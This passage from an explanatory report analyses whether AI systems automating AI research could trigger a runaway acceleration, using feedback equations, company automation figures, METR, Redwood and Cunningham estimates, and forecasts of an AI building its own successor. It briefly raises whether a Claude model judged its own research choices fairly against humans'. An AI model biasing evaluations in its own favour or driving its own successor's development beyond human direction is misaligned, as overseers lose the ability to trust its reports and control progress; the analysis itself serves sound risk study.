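### What could weaken the loop

The simplest limit is the work that people still have to do. If AI takes over a share s of research and does it instantly, research speeds up by at most 1 / (1 − s), which is twofold if AI does half the work and tenfold if it does 90 per cent. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already reached this limit, because Claude generates so much code that human review has become the constraint.

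Experiments also need computing. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a rule of thumb for combining the two inputs, which Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, uses:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

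The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption in its forecasts. Under this rule, doubling labour with the same computing makes research only 1.46 times as fast. The rule replaces λ with 0.55λ in the feedback equation, so a return of 1 falls to 0.55, which is too low to sustain the explosion. Computing would limit research even more if labour were a poorer substitute for it than the rule assumes. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour substitutes for computing, but their results were inconclusive.

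AI may also help with only some of the methods that go into a model. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes the second one 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls to 50.5 per cent of what it was, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on the second step achieves almost nothing. Progress speeds up only temporarily, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They also give the example of software that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, which can improve by a factor of two at most.

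New methods may need larger training runs to pay off, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability and T is training compute. If T stops growing, better methods help until A equals T, and capability then stays at T² however many ideas the AI researchers have. But they also point out that developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they were looking for them. With fixed computing they might have found others.

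Finally, the loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. AI systems could become very good at tasks that a program can check, such as making code faster, while hardly improving at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Someone who tracked only coding benchmarks could mistake it for broad acceleration.

### A rough calculation

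To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues split the effect of algorithmic efficiency on research into two steps. First, better methods make models more capable. In Epoch AI's data, the Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1, or about 4.5 points per doubling of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by the same amount. Second, more capable models increase research effort, by a proportion h for each index point.

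Together, the two steps make research effort proportional to A^(6.5h), where the simple equation had it proportional to A. Progress then accelerates without any growth in staff or computing if

return to research × 6.5 × h > 1

If the return is 1, h has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

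They then estimate the past value of h. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point has added about 9 per cent. The left-hand side comes to 0.56, so the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on its own.

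In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. With the calibration's other numbers held fixed, the threshold changes with that growth rate as follows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Required gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
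| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimate of 9 per cent would pass the threshold at tenfold. That doesn't mean an acceleration has begun, because the fourfold gain is also doubtful, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. But their conclusion depends on both numbers being roughly right, or on the errors offsetting each other.

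Feedback that fails the test can still make progress faster. Suppose staff and computing add n per cent a year to research effort, and call the left-hand side of the condition G. In the long run efficiency grows at

g = (return to research × n) / (1 − G)

With G = 0.56, it grows 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. The rate then levels off, and it stays that high only while staff and computing keep growing. A developer's progress could therefore more than double in speed without leading to an explosion.

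In a second loop, more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next models more capable. In the full version of the model, the strengths of the loops add up. If each index point really brought 8 per cent more revenue, the figure suggested by OpenAI's charts, and developers put it all into training compute at the same rate, this loop would have a strength of 0.08 × 6.5, or 0.52. Added to 0.56, that just exceeds 1. But the 8 per cent is only a correlation, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower because companies have to raise money and build data centres.

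### Anthropic's figures

Most of the evidence about AI's use in AI research comes from companies that sell the AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

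In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" work at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. (Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gives 1 per cent for March.) More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes work AI does in close collaboration with people, and none was at AL5.

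Growth from 1 to 26 per cent in six months means doubling about every five and a half weeks, which can't continue for long because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. The index also measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster the work goes. If Claude had done its 26 per cent instantly and not helped with the rest, research would have sped up by a factor of 1.35.

Choosing what to work on is the part of AI research that AI has taken over least. Anthropic tested Claude's judgment on 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the session up to that point and was asked to propose the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because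 Anthropic picked moments when the human was known to have erred, the 64 per cent figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The 13-point rise is more informative, provided that Claude was fair in comparing its own choices with those of humans.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

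In April 2026, Anthropic judged that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling." Its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), says that AI makes research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

Anthropic has an incentive to report high automation figures, which advertise Claude, but it also has a reason not to find a doubling, which is a threshold in its own risk assessments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier risk report for relying on a staff survey, because people are poor at judging such effects. It also said the report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI does all the research.

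### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Kwa tried to work out how much faster researchers become when they produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest economic model gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The overall gain hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift the time they save to other tasks, so AI must make coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a speed-up of about five times would be enough to produce the same amount. The overall gain is between 2.7 and 2.9 in both cases.

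The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early-2025 METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for this with a middle value and allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as elaborate charts for a single check. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

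Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the staff survey more sharply. Its low-confidence best guess is that AI speeds up research labour by a factor of 1.55. The next table applies Greenblatt's rule with computing held constant and spreads each gain over the same 16 index points.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up | Research speed-up | Gain per index point |
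|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 2.1 | 5% |
| Kwa | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3% |
| Redwood Research | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.5% |

Under this rule, the fourfold gain that staff reported would mean that research had more than doubled in speed, which contradicts Anthropic's own assessment. The lower estimates do not conflict with that assessment. All three gains per point are below even the 7 per cent threshold that goes with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. Allowing for computing therefore strengthens the main finding of Cunningham and colleagues.

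These are averages, and the latest points seem to have added more than the earlier ones. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and eight times two quarters later. By the square-root formula, researchers were 1.6 times as productive by the end of 2025 and 2.8 times by mid-2026. If the index rose at its usual 14 points a year between those dates, each point raised productivity by about 5 per cent in the first period and nearly 9 per cent in the second (before the discount for computing). Some of the extra code may be of low value, but the larger gain per point fits the view of Cunningham and colleagues that the feedback is getting stronger.

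Data from outside the laboratories suggest an even weaker link between code and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity as much as 2.8-fold, but software releases only 1.3-fold. If research productivity scaled with code in the same way, eight times the code would make researchers about 1.7 times as productive, close to the figure from Redwood Research. This is only a rough comparison, because a software release is not a research result.

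### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure counts time spent on failed tasks the same as time spent on successful ones. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

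OpenAI's other figures show how much people still contribute. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did. Naam reads the company's data much more bleakly, putting the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes. If agents are reliable only on tasks that short, researchers have to keep checking them, and Amdahl's law limits the gain. Researchers ran more experiments in August than ever before, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

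Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but its growth shows that OpenAI finds the agents increasingly worth paying for. Research effort may therefore now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimated return to research unless efficiency is also improving faster.

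### Easy improvements and hard ones

How much AI agents achieve depends on how much work others have already done. Anthropic gives each new model it releases code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

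METR ran a harder test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version to start from and up to $10,000 each to spend, but they made only small contributions.

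Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to an apple-picking robot that quickly clears the low branches but leaves the rest to people. In this analogy, a more capable model brings a burst of improvements when it first arrives, because it can reach a little higher than the last one. Lasting acceleration would require each burst to make the next model enough better to find at least as many new improvements. A 52-fold speed-up on neglected code is no evidence of that, since a developer's main training code has very few easy improvements left.

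### Forecasts of an acceleration

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey in which forecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. If effective compute now grows 15-fold a year, tripling the rate would shorten its doubling time from about three months to one. Training compute can't easily grow faster than it does now, so almost all of the increase would have to come from algorithms improving about six times as fast. By the formula above, that requires a G of 0.83. The forecasters were therefore judging whether feedback would become much stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimate it is today, though it could still be below the threshold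 for an explosion.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both concern automation rather than acceleration, so they are not necessarily bolder than the survey. Clark's prediction could come true even if λ + φ is 0.5, in which case each generation of AI would be harder to improve than the last. Participants in a July 2025 expert workshop also disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, according to CSET's report *When AI Builds AI*.

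There has been little time to test the earlier forecasts. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, and OpenAI said it met that target on time. But OpenAI had set and defined the target itself, and it also did the measuring. Kwa wrote in July 2026 that research at Anthropic could reach twice its normal speed in the next year or so. If METR's November figure of 1.9 refers to the pace of research as a whole, and not just to the researchers' own work, he seems to have been right or even too cautious.

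Faster gains on benchmarks would not show that AI doing AI research had caused them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a common expectation that METR's time horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. That could happen even if people did all the research. A better test is whether algorithmic efficiency improves faster than growth in staff and computing can explain. Developers could make this test possible by publishing what they spend on each.
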